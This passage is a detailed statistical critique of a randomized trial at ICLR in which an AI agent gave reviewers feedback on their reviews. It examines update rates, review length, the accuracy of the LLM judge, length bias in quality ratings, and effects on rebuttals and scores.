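Reviews of the same paper address the same strengths and flaws, and the same authors reply to them. Four reviews of one paper therefore provide less independent evidence than four reviews of different papers. A standard test that ignores this will make the results look more certain than they are, and the preprint describes no adjustment for it.

A common formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The variance of the estimated difference grows by a factor of

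1 + (*m* − 1) × *a* × *r*

where *m* is the number of reviews per paper, *a* is how strongly reviews of one paper tend to share a group, and *r* is how strongly their outcomes are correlated. At ICLR, *m* was about 3.9. Two reviews of one paper always shared a group in the "none" and "all" arms, and did so about half the time in the "half" arm if the team in effect tossed a coin for each review. That makes *a* about 0.67.

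The preprint gives no value for *r*. If it was 0.3, the standard errors should be about a quarter larger than a simple test would give. If it was 0.6, they should be almost half as large again. A result with a p-value of exactly 0.001 would then move to about 0.009 or 0.025. (All of this is our arithmetic, and it assumes that the original tests treated reviews as independent.)

The differences in the length of rebuttals and replies, which Thakkar and colleagues report at p ≤ 0.001, would therefore probably remain significant after an adjustment. The difference in how many reviewers edited a score before the rebuttal period might not, since they report it only at p ≤ 0.05. Reviews by the same person are also related, but this matters much less in this formula because the team assigned different papers independently.

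In their ICML trial, Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the paper as the unit of analysis. In one part of the trial, they took 940 papers reviewed by both randomized groups of reviewers and compared the two groups' reviews of each paper. The "half" arm at ICLR would have allowed a similar comparison on roughly 3,850 papers.

### Was there a preregistration?

In a preregistration, researchers publicly record their main outcomes and methods of analysis before they see the results. This makes it harder to choose, even unintentionally, the outcomes or definitions that make the results look best. A search found no preregistration for the ICLR trial, although one may exist. The preprint and the results post both mention ethics review but not registration. In the announcement, Zou told reviewers that feedback would go to a random subset "to enable comparisons and assess its impact",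 but named no outcomes or hypotheses.

The team had some freedom in its analysis. For example, it chose how large an edit counted as an update and whether to combine the "half" and "all" arms when comparing acceptance rates. Both choices seem reasonable, but there is no public record of when the team made them.

We counted 17 comparisons with the control group in the preprint, including changes in five scores over two periods. If the suggestions had no effect, we would still expect about one of the 17 to reach p ≤ 0.05 by chance. This is another reason to be cautious about the score edits before the rebuttal period, but chance is a much less likely explanation for the differences in rebuttal and reply length.

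## How much did reviewers change their reviews?

The clearest effect of the feedback was on whether reviewers revised at all. They updated about a quarter of the reviews on which the agent posted feedback, compared with fewer than one in ten in the control group:

| Group | Reviews | Updated reviews | Share updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 18,946 | 5,031 | 26.6% |
| Control group | 22,364 | 2,103 | 9.4% |

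We calculate that the 17-point gap is about 46 times its standard error if we treat every review as independent. Even with a generous allowance for the similarity between reviews of the same paper, chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

A review counted as updated if its text changed by an edit distance of more than 5. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another, and programmers usually count it in characters. Thakkar and colleagues don't give their unit, but if they counted characters, adding the word "significantly" would have made a review count as updated. They used the same threshold for both groups, and ignored edits that control reviewers made in the first hour, when the other group was still waiting for feedback. The low threshold therefore can't explain the gap between the groups, but some updates were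 probably very small.

### How many updates the feedback caused

Of the 18,946 reviewers who received feedback, 5,031 (27%) updated their reviews. At the control group's rate, about 1,780 would have done so without feedback (35% of the updates). The feedback therefore caused roughly 3,250 updates, or one for every six recipients (our arithmetic). The preprint's abstract cites the 27% figure as a sign that many reviewers found the feedback helpful enough to act on, but that figure includes those who would have revised anyway.

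This calculation assumes that recipients would otherwise have behaved like the control group, but that group also includes clear reviews that the agent would have left alone. If reviewers never revised those clear reviews, the share of updates that would have happened anyway rises to 42%. "About a third" is a reasonable estimate of that share, though it could be somewhat too high or too low.

One update per six recipients is a large effect for an optional suggestion. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on authors. The researchers randomized about 31,000 preprints on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before publication, and emailed the authors in one group a link to AI-generated feedback. Over the next month, the emails led to about one extra revision per 200 papers, a 12.55% increase over a very low revision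 rate.

The two numbers measure different things, and posting a new version of a paper takes far more effort than editing a review. The timing also favoured ICLR. Wang and colleagues wrote to authors one to five months after those authors had posted their papers, when many had presumably moved on. ICLR's reviewers received the agent's feedback about an hour after submitting their reviews, while the paper was still fresh in their minds. Those who had met the deadline also had at least a week left to make changes.

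### Which reviewers revised

Thakkar and colleagues suggest that early submitters updated their reviews more often because they were better organized, but they may also have done so because they had more time. A reviewer who submitted on 20 October had 23 days to revise before the review period closed on 12 November, while one who submitted on the deadline had eight.

If early submitters revised more because they had more time, an earlier deadline or a longer revision period should lead to more updates at other conferences. If organized people tend both to submit early and to revise, moving the deadline would do little to make others revise. Most reviews arrived close to the deadline, so the 26.6% update rate mostly reflects late submitters.

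In the survey by Chen and colleagues, a much higher share of reviewers, 29 of 51, said they had revised their reviews after receiving feedback. Another 11 said they had intended to but didn't. The researchers' explanation, which seems right, is that volunteers for a study of the tool were probably more engaged than the average reviewer. The respondents were also reporting on themselves, and nobody compared the two versions of their reviews.

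Part of the difference may come from whether reviews or people are counted. Thakkar and colleagues often write about "reviewers", but their 26.6% is a share of reviews, and many people wrote more than one. If a person received feedback on two reviews and had an independent 26.6% chance of updating each, they would have had a 46% chance of updating at least one (our arithmetic). The chances were probably not independent, since some people revise much more readily than others, but the share of people who revised at least one review must have been higher than 26.6% unless people with several reviews were unusually reluctant to revise.

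In the survey, more experienced reviewers were less likely to edit their reviews, with a correlation of −0.30. This could easily be due to chance, because the correlation is modest, the sample was small, and Chen and colleagues also tested several other characteristics, none of which predicted revision.

### How much longer the reviews became

The team measured a review's length as the number of words in its four text sections, and compared the first version with the one authors saw when the rebuttal period began.

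| Group | Average change in length |
|---|---|
| Control group | +7.0 words |
| Feedback group | +21.0 words |
| Recipients that reviewers updated | +80.3 words |
| Recipients that reviewers did not update | +2.1 words |

The causal effect is 14 words, the difference between the first two rows. Thakkar and colleagues call this a 200% increase, meaning that reviews grew three times as much in the feedback group as in the control group, not that they became three times as long. The preprint doesn't give the average review length, so the percentage increase in length is unknown.

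Only 84.3% of the feedback group received feedback, so dividing the 14-word difference between the groups by that share gives about 17 extra words per recipient (our arithmetic). This assumes that selection alone changed nothing, which the published averages allow us to check roughly. For the feedback group as a whole to have gained 21 words on average, the 3,521 selected reviews without feedback must have gained an average of about 11, which is not far from the control group's 7.

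Seventeen added words is about one sentence, which a reviewer could type in under a minute. The abstract and the Zou and Thakkar blog post both highlight a figure of 80 words, but that figure covers only the reviews that reviewers chose to revise, a quarter of those that received feedback. It also includes whatever those reviewers would have added without feedback.

The control group gives a rough idea of how much reviewers add when they revise without feedback. If all of the group's growth came from its 2,103 updated reviews, they gained about 74 words each on average. If the other control reviews gained 2.1 words each, as did the reviews that received feedback but were not updated, the updated ones gained about 54. Revisions made without feedback were therefore probably not much shorter than the 80-word revisions made with it. The feedback seems mainly to have led more reviewers to revise,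 rather than to have made each revision much longer.

A rough breakdown supports this. If we value each extra revision at the length of a typical control revision, the increase in the number of revisions accounts for somewhere between three-fifths and four-fifths of the growth in recipients' reviews beyond that of the control group. Longer revisions account for most of the rest. (All of this is our arithmetic.)

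The estimate of 54 words is sensitive to the gain assumed for reviews without an update, because the control group has almost ten of them for each updated review. If they gained 4 words each instead of 2, the estimate for updated reviews would fall to about 36. The 2.1-word gain for reviews without an update is also slightly puzzling, since a change of fewer than five characters can hardly add two words. Perhaps the team counted edit distance in words, or included edits from the first hour when it measured length but not when it counted updates.

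A few reviews may also have a large influence on the averages. The preprint reports the 14-word difference as significant at the 0.01 level but not at 0.001. With more than 22,000 reviews in each group, an ordinary t-test would give a result that weak only if changes in length had a standard deviation of at least about 450 words (our arithmetic). That would be a very large spread, given that most reviews barely changed. Some reviewers may have submitted a placeholder and written the real review later, or the team may have used a different test. The preprint doesn't give median changes or averages without the most extreme reviews, which would help show whether a few reviews strongly affect the averages. The evidence that reviews became longer is therefore weaker than the evidence that more reviewers revised.

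A reviewer interviewed by Chen and colleagues described a more typical-sounding revision, in which he added "two or three sentences" based on the suggestions, lengthening his comments from about 200 words to about 250. Among the 19 survey respondents who described their revisions, nine had added content such as explanations or examples, six had made their wording clearer and five had given authors more concrete guidance. Length is a reasonable indicator of added content but may miss clearer wording entirely, since a clearer sentence can be shorter.

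### How many suggestions reviewers used

The email alone might have prompted reviewers to reread and revise their reviews, so an increase in revisions doesn't show that they followed the advice. Wang and colleagues had the same problem because their control group also received no message. They argue that a mass email without real feedback might have looked like spam, making it a poor comparison. That argument is much weaker for ICLR, because reviewers would probably have read an official message about a review they had just submitted.

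Wang and colleagues cited authors' later use of AI writing tools and tendency to make more substantive edits as evidence that the authors had engaged with the content. The ICLR team had more direct evidence, because it could compare each suggestion with the text the reviewer then wrote.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had also written the feedback, judged whether reviewers had incorporated each suggestion. For each feedback item on an updated review, the model received the original and revised reviews, the reviewer's comment and the suggestion. It was instructed to look for changes that were "clear and quite explicit", and to answer no if the original comment still appeared word for word in the revised review.

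The 5,031 updated reviews had received 18,322 feedback items, and the judge counted 12,222 of them (66.7%) as incorporated. The average share per review was slightly higher, at 69.3%, because reviewers who received fewer items tended to use a larger proportion of them. Reviewers used at least one item in 89% of updated reviews, or 23.6% of all reviews that received feedback.

The number of suggestions seems to have had little to do, on average, with whether reviewers revised. Among reviews that received feedback, those that were updated had received an average of 3.6 suggestions, and those that were not had received 3.7 (our arithmetic).

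Most suggestions went unused because most reviewers who received them never updated their reviews. By our calculation, reviewers incorporated 17.5% of the 69,836 suggestions the agent posted. The preprint gives 17.7%, or about 140 more suggestions, without explaining the difference.

The rate varied little between the five types of suggestion that Thakkar and colleagues identified, from 14% for suggestions about figures and format to 18% for requests to specify analyses, baselines or references and for requests about theory. They report no statistically significant differences and infer that reviewers found no type more useful than another. The lack of significance is surprising with so many items, because even if only 1% of them concerned figures and format, a gap of four percentage points would be about three standard errors (our arithmetic, treating items as independent). Reviewers may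 well have been less keen on advice about figures, which the agent couldn't see.

The judge also had to sort every item by whether it was meant to fix a vague comment, a misreading or an unprofessional remark. The preprint doesn't report how many items fell into each category. Those counts would have shown how often the agent raised the two rarer problems, at least among updated reviews, and whether reviewers accepted being told that they had overlooked something.

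A suggestion counted as incorporated also didn't necessarily cause the change. We estimated that about 1,780 recipients would have updated their reviews without feedback, but only about 560 made updates that used no suggestion. Unless the feedback discouraged some people from revising, at least 1,200 of those who would have updated anyway made a change that the judge credited to the agent. Many of them probably did take the advice, but some might have made the same change without it. The team could have estimated how many by also running the agent on control reviews and using the judge to measure how often reviewers made the suggested changes without having seen them.

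### How accurate the judge was

To test the judge, the team labelled 222 items by hand, taken from 63 randomly chosen updated reviews. Thakkar and colleagues report that the judge agreed with these labels 92% of the time, with a false positive rate of 5.9% and a false negative rate of 0.9%. The counts behind those figures are as follows:

| | Labelled incorporated | Labelled not incorporated | Total |
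|---|---|---|---|
| Judged incorporated | 130 | 13 | 143 |
| Judged not incorporated | 2 | 77 | 79 |
| Total | 132 | 90 | 222 |

We reconstructed the table from numbers in the preprint. With 15 disagreements, the accuracy is 93%, slightly better than the stated 92%. The stated false positive rate of 5.9% is a more serious problem. It is 13 divided by all 222 items, but a false positive rate normally means the share of true negatives that a test wrongly calls positive. People had decided in 90 cases that a reviewer had not used a suggestion, and the judge disagreed in 13 of them, or 14%.

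The team then reviewed the disagreements and decided that the human labeller had been wrong in eight of the 13 false positives and in both false negatives. It attributed the other five false positives to differences of opinion about partial changes. It reports a corrected false positive rate of 2.25%, again as a share of all items. The conventional rate on the corrected labels is five out of 84, or about 6%.

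This correction could only raise the judge's measured accuracy. The team doesn't describe rechecking any of the 207 items on which the labels and the judge agreed, so shared errors would have gone unnoticed. Whoever rechecked the other 15 apparently knew the judge's answer and had read its reasoning, which can be persuasive even when it is wrong. A fairer check would have had a second person label all 222 items without seeing either set of answers.

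But these errors make little difference to the total. In the sample, the judge counted 143 items as incorporated, compared with 132 in the original labels and 138 in the corrected ones. If it overcounted by the same proportion across the whole trial, the true total was between about 11,300 and 11,800 instead of 12,222 (our arithmetic), and reviewers still used around one suggestion in six.

### Two revisions in detail

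The total counts every incorporated item equally, but reviewers used the suggestions in very different ways. Thakkar and colleagues picked three revisions to publish as illustrations, so these may not be typical. One is a reworded question about the language model Llama. The other two began as similar one-line complaints about a paper's scope.

The reviewer in one of these cases had objected that three theorems "require the notion of interpolation", which they called a strong assumption. The paper was about federated learning, in which many devices or organizations (the clients) train a shared model without pooling their data. Each client *i* has a function *f*ᵢ that measures how badly a model fits its own data. Interpolation means that there is a single model *x*\* for which

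∇*f*ᵢ(*x*\*) = 0 for every client *i*

This theory usually covers convex problems, where a gradient of zero means that the client can't improve on the model. The assumption is therefore that one model can suit every client perfectly, which is unlikely if their data differ a lot.

The agent's feedback was to explain why the assumption was a problem here, consider whether it would fail for particular kinds of federated learning, and propose ways to relax or justify it. The reviewer's comment grew from 17 words to about 150. In the new version, the reviewer acknowledges that the paper explains when the assumption holds, then compares it with earlier work on two algorithms, FedProx and FedExProx. In FedProx, each client solves a small optimization problem of its own instead of running ordinary training steps (Li and Richtárik, 2024, *On the Convergence of FedProx with Extrapolation and Inexact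 Prox*). FedExProx speeds this up by having the central server move further in the direction of the clients' combined answer.

The reviewer wrote that the original analysis of FedProx did not need interpolation, and that the FedExProx paper, *The Power of Extrapolation in Federated Learning*, assumed it in the main text but showed in an appendix how the algorithm behaved without it. The paper's abstract confirms that its theory covers only the interpolation setting. The reviewer asked the authors either to describe how their own algorithm behaves outside that setting or to explain why the proof is hard to extend.

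The agent's suggestion included a request for reasons but mentioned none of this literature, which the reviewer supplied from their own knowledge or reading. The reviewer never answered the question about which kinds of federated learning would break the assumption. They also softened the objection, calling what had been a strong assumption "an avenue for future work". The authors got a much clearer request, but an area chair might have given the longer comment less weight than the original.

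In the other case, the reviewer copied the agent's two questions, which were how the approach might be adapted to object detection and segmentation (finding objects in an image and tracing their outlines) and what "unique challenges" would arise. The paper under review used a "visual memory". *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues, 2024) uses this term for a system that classifies an image by searching a database for similar ones.

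The reviewer left the original complaint as it was and put the questions after it. The questions added 23 words, more than feedback added on average to a recipient's review. The authors now had questions they could answer with a paragraph of informed speculation. But the comment still didn't explain why a paper about classification should cover other tasks, and all the new content came from the agent. The reviewer may have cared about the answers, or may only have wanted to deal with the suggestion quickly.

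This revision shouldn't count as incorporated under the judge's written instructions, because the original comment still appears word for word. If the judge had applied that rule strictly, it would have missed many revisions in which reviewers kept a comment and added to it, and the total of 12,222 would be too low. The validation suggests that such misses were rare, since the judge missed only two items that people had labelled as incorporated, and the team later agreed with the judge on both. But the preprint doesn't give the labellers' instructions, and if the labellers followed the same rule, the validation couldn't have detected these misses.

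## Were the revised reviews better?

To find out whether revised reviews were better, and not just longer, Thakkar and colleagues asked two AI researchers to compare the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which. The researchers preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The revised versions were from before the rebuttal period, so they didn't include changes that reviewers made after hearing from the papers' authors.

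If we treat the pairs as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 94% (our arithmetic), so chance can't explain the preference. The interval accounts only for chance in which eligible reviews the team drew, not for the two researchers' tastes or the eligibility rule.

The preprint doesn't report who the two researchers were, whether they could consult the papers, whether each judged all 100 pairs, how often they agreed, or whether they could call a tie. *Personal thoughts on a randomized study of LM-based review feedback agent* argues that the result would be more convincing if they were known to be good reviewers and had used the conference's review guidelines.

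The blinding may also have been fairly weak. In two of the three revisions the team published, the reviewer kept the original point and added to it. Anyone who knew what the trial was about could often have guessed which version in such a pair came second.

### Which reviews the researchers compared

The team chose the 100 examples from updated reviews that had received three or four suggestions and incorporated more than 60% of them. These reviewers had therefore used at least two of three suggestions, or at least three of four.

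Thakkar and colleagues wanted to test typical updated reviews. They chose the 60% threshold because reviewers who updated had used about 67% of their suggestions on average. But the lowest possible rate in the sample was two out of three, or 67%, so reviewers in the sample must have used a larger share of their suggestions than updating reviewers did in general.

The rule also favoured visible improvements. A language model had already judged that these reviewers had clearly followed most of their suggestions, and most suggestions asked for more detail. The two researchers were in effect judging whether following advice to be more specific had made the reviews better, so it isn't surprising that they usually preferred the revision. The 11% of cases in which they didn't are arguably more interesting, but the preprint gives no examples.

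In their blog post, Zou and Thakkar wrote that researchers found the feedback "improved review quality in 89% of the cases". Reviewers did not change almost three-quarters of the reviews that received feedback, so the 89% can't refer to all of those reviews, although a reader could easily think it does.

Reviewers used at least one suggestion in 23.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback. On the generous assumption that 89% of those improved, including the ones that used too few suggestions to qualify for the test, about 4,000 reviews got better, or roughly one in five of those that received feedback (our arithmetic). Some of them would have improved without any feedback.

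### What the comparison left out

The researchers didn't see any reviews from the control group, where reviewers updated 2,103 reviews without feedback. People usually revise a text because they think they can improve it, so many of those revisions were probably improvements too.

The preprint gives no way to tell how often the researchers would have preferred the revised version in control pairs. If the figure were 80%, the feedback would have done little to make each revision better, and its main benefit would have been to persuade more people to revise. If it were 55%, the advice itself would look much more valuable.

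The test also measured quality narrowly. The team wanted to know whether the revised reviews were clearer, more specific and more actionable, and reported a single overall preference. It did not report checking whether the criticisms were true.

### Do readers mistake length for quality?

Updated reviews grew by an average of 80 words, so the revised review in most pairs was probably longer. This is a problem if readers rate reviews higher just for being long. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025), in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, tested for this bias at NeurIPS 2022, another large machine-learning conference.

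The researchers picked ten papers and took one review of each at random. They wrote a longer version of each review by hand, trying to add words without adding anything useful. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract, spelled out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers and added a sentence announcing each section. The average length rose from 268 words to 755.

The preprint version, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues' *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), reproduces some of these reviews in full. In one, the reviewer began a criticism with the words "Training efficiency." The padded version replaced those words with a sentence saying that the second con, in the reviewer's opinion, regarded the training efficiency, and left the rest of the criticism unchanged.

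The evaluators were 458 NeurIPS reviewers and meta-reviewers (the equivalent of ICLR's area chairs). The team gave each of them a paper they hadn't handled and either the short or the long version of one of its reviews, chosen at random. Evaluators scored the review's overall quality from 1 to 7 and rated their agreement with four statements about it on a five-point scale.

| Measure | Scale | Average gain from padding |
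|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 7 points | 0.56 |
| Covers all the required aspects | 5 points | 0.83 |
| Gives authors constructive feedback | 5 points | 0.37 |
| Supports its evaluations well | 5 points | 0.31 |
| Shows an adequate understanding of the paper | 5 points | 0.25 |

Padding raised the average overall score from 3.73 to 4.29, on a scale where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good". A randomly chosen rating of a long version had a 64% chance of being higher than a randomly chosen rating of the short version of the same review, with ties split evenly. Without any bias, the chance would be 50%. The effect was somewhat smaller among meta-reviewers, who read many reviews, than among reviewers (0.39 points compared with 0.58).

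Padded reviews may have deserved some of their gain in coverage. The questionnaire asked whether the review commented adequately on soundness, presentation and contribution, and a padded review that put the reviewer's ratings of these into words did say more about them. That can't explain the gain in constructiveness, because the padding was supposed to contain no new advice for authors.

Thakkar and colleagues cite the NeurIPS study as evidence that length easily sways people who judge reviews, and they suggest that language models might judge them more consistently. But they report no check for length bias in their own comparison. Using a language model might not have solved the problem either, since Goldberg and colleagues cite several studies in which models that graded text also favoured longer answers.

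### Evaluators often disagree, and authors prefer praise

Goldberg and colleagues also collected 24,638 evaluations of 9,870 unaltered NeurIPS reviews. To measure agreement, they found pairs of evaluators who had scored the same two reviews and checked whether both evaluators ranked the reviews in the same order. Leaving out ties, evaluators disagreed about 28% to 32% of the time, depending on the measure, compared with the 50% expected from random scores.

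They also fitted a statistical model that split each overall score into the quality of the review, the evaluator's general leniency and a remainder. We calculate from their estimates that review quality accounted for only about a third of the variation in individual scores from evaluators outside the paper's own review process.

Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* They had to write new guidelines for rating reviews because their evaluators agreed poorly when they tried to reuse another team's.

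The 89% figure in the ICLR trial must have come from something that consistently favoured the revised reviews, such as real improvement, a preference for longer reviews, or a guess about which version was newer. Frequent careless choices by the two researchers would have pushed it towards 50%.

*Personal thoughts* argues that authors, reviewers and area chairs should have been the judges, because review quality affects them. The survey that Zou promised would have asked them, but authors are also biased towards reviews that favour their papers. Goldberg and colleagues compared 418 pairs of reviews. In each pair, the same author had rated one review that recommended accepting their paper and one that recommended rejecting it. The two reviews were similar in length, and people other than the authors had rated them within a point of each other. Authors still scored the favourable review 1.41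 points higher on average, about two and a half times the effect of padding.

*The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) tries to avoid both biases. It proposes releasing reviews to authors in two stages, and cites the padding experiment as a reason to limit the length of what they see in the first stage.

Authors' bias towards favourable reviews matters less in a randomized trial. If the feedback and control groups contain about the same mix of harsh and generous reviews, the bias affects ratings about equally in both, and the difference between the groups is still informative. A survey of ICLR authors could therefore have been useful, as long as the team compared answers by group and allowed for who chose to respond.

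### How much of the 89% could be length?

Length bias probably explains only part of the preference. The NeurIPS team added 487 words to the average review, while ICLR reviewers who updated their reviews added 80. If the bias grows in proportion to the words added, 80 words would raise a score by about 0.09 points on the seven-point scale. Reviewers in the ICLR sample had followed at least two suggestions and may well have added more than 80 words, but even 200 would raise it by only about 0.23 points (our arithmetic).

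This estimate is rough because the two tests differ. Each NeurIPS evaluator saw one version of a review, while the ICLR researchers chose between two versions that shared most of their text. When the versions are that similar, a slight preference for length could decide many of the choices. But someone comparing two versions can also see exactly what the reviewer added, and is more likely to notice if it's filler.

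The published revisions also add useful detail. The reviewer who had objected to the interpolation assumption added relevant earlier work and a request that the authors could act on. Another reviewer had asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" The agent pointed out that the paper seemed to report results for one Llama model, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama3 with a particular dataset. The new question is only four words longer, but the authors now know which experiment the reviewer wants, so a preference for that revision would have little to do with length.

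However, the team picked the examples it published, and in one of them the reviewer only pasted in two questions the agent had written. We guess that most of the 89% reflects real gains in specificity, since the reviewers in the sample had followed advice to be specific. The preprint doesn't contain the data needed to check this.

### Which comparisons would settle it

The best way to separate substance from length would be to pad the original review with filler to the length of the revised one and compare the two. If readers still rated the revised version much higher, its extra length couldn't be the reason. Different people should rate the two versions, as at NeurIPS, because a reader who saw both might spot the padding and mark it down.

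Other comparisons would answer other questions:

| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Revised review and original (the test the team ran) | The combined effect of new content and extra length |
| Revised review and original padded to the same length | The effect of new content |
| Padded original and plain original | These readers' bias towards length |
| Original and revised versions from the control group | How much reviewers improve their reviews without feedback |
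| Final reviews from the whole feedback group and the whole control group | The average effect of offering feedback |

The last comparison is the only one in the table that would make full use of the randomization, because it includes reviews that nobody revised. It would also need the most work. The feedback caused extra updates in about one in seven reviews in the feedback group. If each of those improved by one point on the NeurIPS scale, the group's average would rise by 0.14 points. A team would need about 1,300 reviews from each group, each rated once by a different person, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference if the ratings were as noisy as those at NeurIPS (our arithmetic). That is much less reading than NeurIPS volunteers did in 2022.

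The ICLR team could check whether length explains the preference without collecting new judgements, by reporting the results separately for revisions that added many words and revisions that added few or none. If the preference were about equally strong in both groups, length would be a much less convincing explanation.

Automated measures could cover every review. Kuznetsov and colleagues score reviews on six measures, including length, the number of requests to the authors, how actionable the criticisms are, and how closely they are tied to the paper. The last two are averages across a review's criticisms, so padding wouldn't automatically raise them. Computing all six takes about four seconds per review, or about 50 hours for all 44,831 by our calculation. The combined score correlated moderately to strongly with human ratings (0.5 to 0.8).

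Kuznetsov and colleagues found that the median score rose at ICLR in 2025, although the increase may have been too small to matter in practice. This is weak evidence of the agent's effect, because many other things can change from year to year, and the median also rose at NeurIPS in 2025. Comparing the feedback and control groups on the same measures would be much more informative, and Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest using their framework for trials of this kind. An outside team would first need to know which reviews ICLR had selected to receive feedback.

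## Did the suggestions affect author discussions, scores or acceptance?

The suggestions made discussions between authors and reviewers slightly longer. They changed scores very little, and any effect on acceptance was too small for the trial to detect. Thakkar and colleagues report these results:

| Outcome | Control group | Feedback group | Reported significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of authors' rebuttals | 807 words | 855 words | p ≤ 0.001 |
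| Average length of reviewers' replies | 110 words | 116 words | p ≤ 0.001 |
| Reviewers who edited a score before the rebuttal period | 7.5% | 8.1% | p ≤ 0.05 |
| Reviewers who edited a score during the rebuttal period | 30.6% | 31.7% | No test reported |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% | Not significant |

The 8.1% and 31.7% figures may cover only recipients. The two acceptance columns compare papers with no selected reviews to papers with at least one.

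### Why did authors write more?

Authors wrote 48 more words, or 6%, in reply to each review in the feedback group. For a paper whose four reviews were all in that group, this is about 190 extra words. Reviewers' replies were only six words longer.

Thakkar and colleagues suggest that clearer criticisms let authors give fuller answers. Zou and Thakkar write more cautiously that the longer discussions "could be due to" clearer reviews.

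A less flattering explanation is that longer reviews take more writing to answer. Authors who want a higher score can hardly ignore a request, even if the reviewer added it only because the agent suggested it.

Typical review lengths give a rough idea of how much this could explain. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 75,000 reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025. From its averages, we calculate that a review had about 440 words, of which about 285 were in the weaknesses and questions sections. The 14 words that feedback added were therefore about 3% of a review. If authors write in proportion to the length of the whole review, those 14 words would lead them to write about 26 extra words of rebuttal. If they respond only to weaknesses and questions, and all 14 words went there, they would write about 40 extra words.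 Length alone could account for between half and four-fifths of the 48-word difference. But rebuttals don't really grow in proportion to reviews, since one short request can lead to a new experiment and a page of results.

Both explanations assume that the suggestions worked by changing the text of reviews, but the published averages do not fit that assumption easily. Authors wrote an average of 896 words in reply to updated reviews and 840 in reply to reviews that were left unchanged after feedback. If changes in the text explain the whole effect, authors would have written only about 680 words in reply to the updated reviews had there been no feedback (our arithmetic, assuming that authors replied to the same share of reviews in each group). That is possible if the reviewers who updated had started with unusually short reviews. Otherwise, the suggestions must have had some of their effect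 in another way.

For example, an official email about their review may have led reviewers to take a more active part in the later discussion and ask authors more follow-up questions. This would matter if the team counted everything authors wrote in a thread and not just their first reply, but how the team counted is unclear from the preprint. Authors may also have put more effort into all their replies once one reviewer had given them useful feedback.

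### What would separate the explanations?

Rebuttal length is a weak measure of how good the discussion was. An author might write 900 words because a reviewer asked good questions, or because the reviewer misunderstood the paper and needed a long correction. Thakkar and colleagues also conclude that the feedback led to "more engagement and satisfaction" among authors and reviewers, but they report no measure of satisfaction.

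The share of people who took part would be a more direct measure of engagement. Kargaran and colleagues found that authors replied to 73% of ICLR 2025 reviews, and that reviewers joined the discussion in 51% of cases. Thakkar and colleagues don't report these shares for the two groups. If they counted reviewers who didn't reply as writing zero words, then by our arithmetic a rise in participation from 50% to just under 53% would explain the whole difference in reply length, even if no individual reply got longer.

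The content of the rebuttals would help most. Kargaran and colleagues used a language model to label the rebuttal strategies authors used for a sample of 4,000 papers, including evidence-backed clarifications and vague, generic defences. If clearer criticisms allowed better answers, rebuttals in the feedback group should contain more evidence and fewer generic defences. If authors were only responding to a longer list of requests, the number of points should rise while the mix of strategies stays about the same. This check would be cheap, since all the computation for their study, which included similar labelling of reviews, cost $500.

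A comparison with the control group's updated reviews would also be useful. If authors wrote just as much in reply to each word those reviewers added, the agent's emphasis on specificity probably didn't cause the longer rebuttals. This would be weaker evidence than a randomized comparison because the two sets of reviewers may differ.

### Scores barely moved

Before the rebuttal period, 8.1% of reviewers with feedback edited at least one score, compared with 7.5% of the control group. The difference is about 110 reviewers among the 18,946 who received feedback. The share who updated their review text was 17 percentage points higher with feedback, so the feedback produced only about one extra score edit for every 30 extra text updates (our arithmetic). Reviewers who took the advice mostly revised their explanations without changing their scores. The organizers wanted this, since they had told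 the agent to ignore comments about scores.

The gap was 1.1 percentage points during the rebuttal period, when score changes are much more common. We calculate a p-value between 0.01 and 0.02 if we treat every review as independent. A reasonable allowance for the similarity between reviews of the same paper raises it to between 0.05 and 0.10, so the difference may well be due to chance.

Thakkar and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in the average change of any of the five scores, in either period. This is consistent with the small increase in edits. In the 2025 data that Kargaran and colleagues collected, 23% of reviewers raised their overall rating after the rebuttal and 1% lowered it, and the average rating rose from 4.78 to 5.15. If the extra edits in the feedback group were typical, they would have raised the group's average rating by about 0.015 points on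 the ten-point scale (our arithmetic), far too little to matter for most papers.

The groups were so large that finding no difference in average ratings is fairly strong evidence that any effect on the average was very small. We estimate that the trial would probably have detected a difference of about 0.03 points, based on how much ratings usually change during a rebuttal. Some reviewers could still have become harsher while others became more generous.

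In Kargaran and colleagues' data, the share of ICLR reviewers who changed their overall rating rose from about 19% in 2024 to 25% in 2025. The randomized comparison suggests that the new agent accounted for only about half a percentage point of that increase across the conference.

### Why reviewers who updated changed their scores differently

Differences were larger between recipients who updated their reviews and those who didn't. Before the rebuttal period, those who updated were more likely to lower their soundness score and raise their confidence. During the rebuttal period, they raised every score except confidence by more than the others did. Thakkar and colleagues infer that these reviewers had become more confident in their assessments and were much more engaged in the rebuttal.

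Reviewers chose whether to update their reviews, so this comparison can't show whether the feedback caused the early changes. The feedback may have worked by making reviewers explain exactly why, for example, an assumption is unrealistic, which could lead them to see the flaw as more serious and feel surer of having understood the paper. But a reviewer who reread the paper and found a new flaw would also have edited the review, lowered the soundness score and felt more confident, even if the agent's advice had no influence.

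The later increases have similar problems. Kargaran and colleagues found that the reviewer's initial rating was the strongest predictor of a change in rating, and that low ratings were more likely to rise. Increases were also more likely when the paper's other reviewers gave high ratings or the reviewer wrote more messages. If the reviewers who updated tended to start with lower scores or to write more in discussions, they would have raised their scores more often anyway. Some may also have been restoring a soundness score they had recently lowered.

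The team could check this by making the same comparison in the control group. If reviewers who updated their reviews there also lowered soundness scores early and raised most scores later, the pattern probably reflects the kind of reviewer who revises. Comparing the randomized groups is only a weak test, because even if each revision caused by feedback led to a rating increase 0.2 points larger than usual, the average difference between the groups would be only about 0.03 points, near the limit of what the trial could detect.

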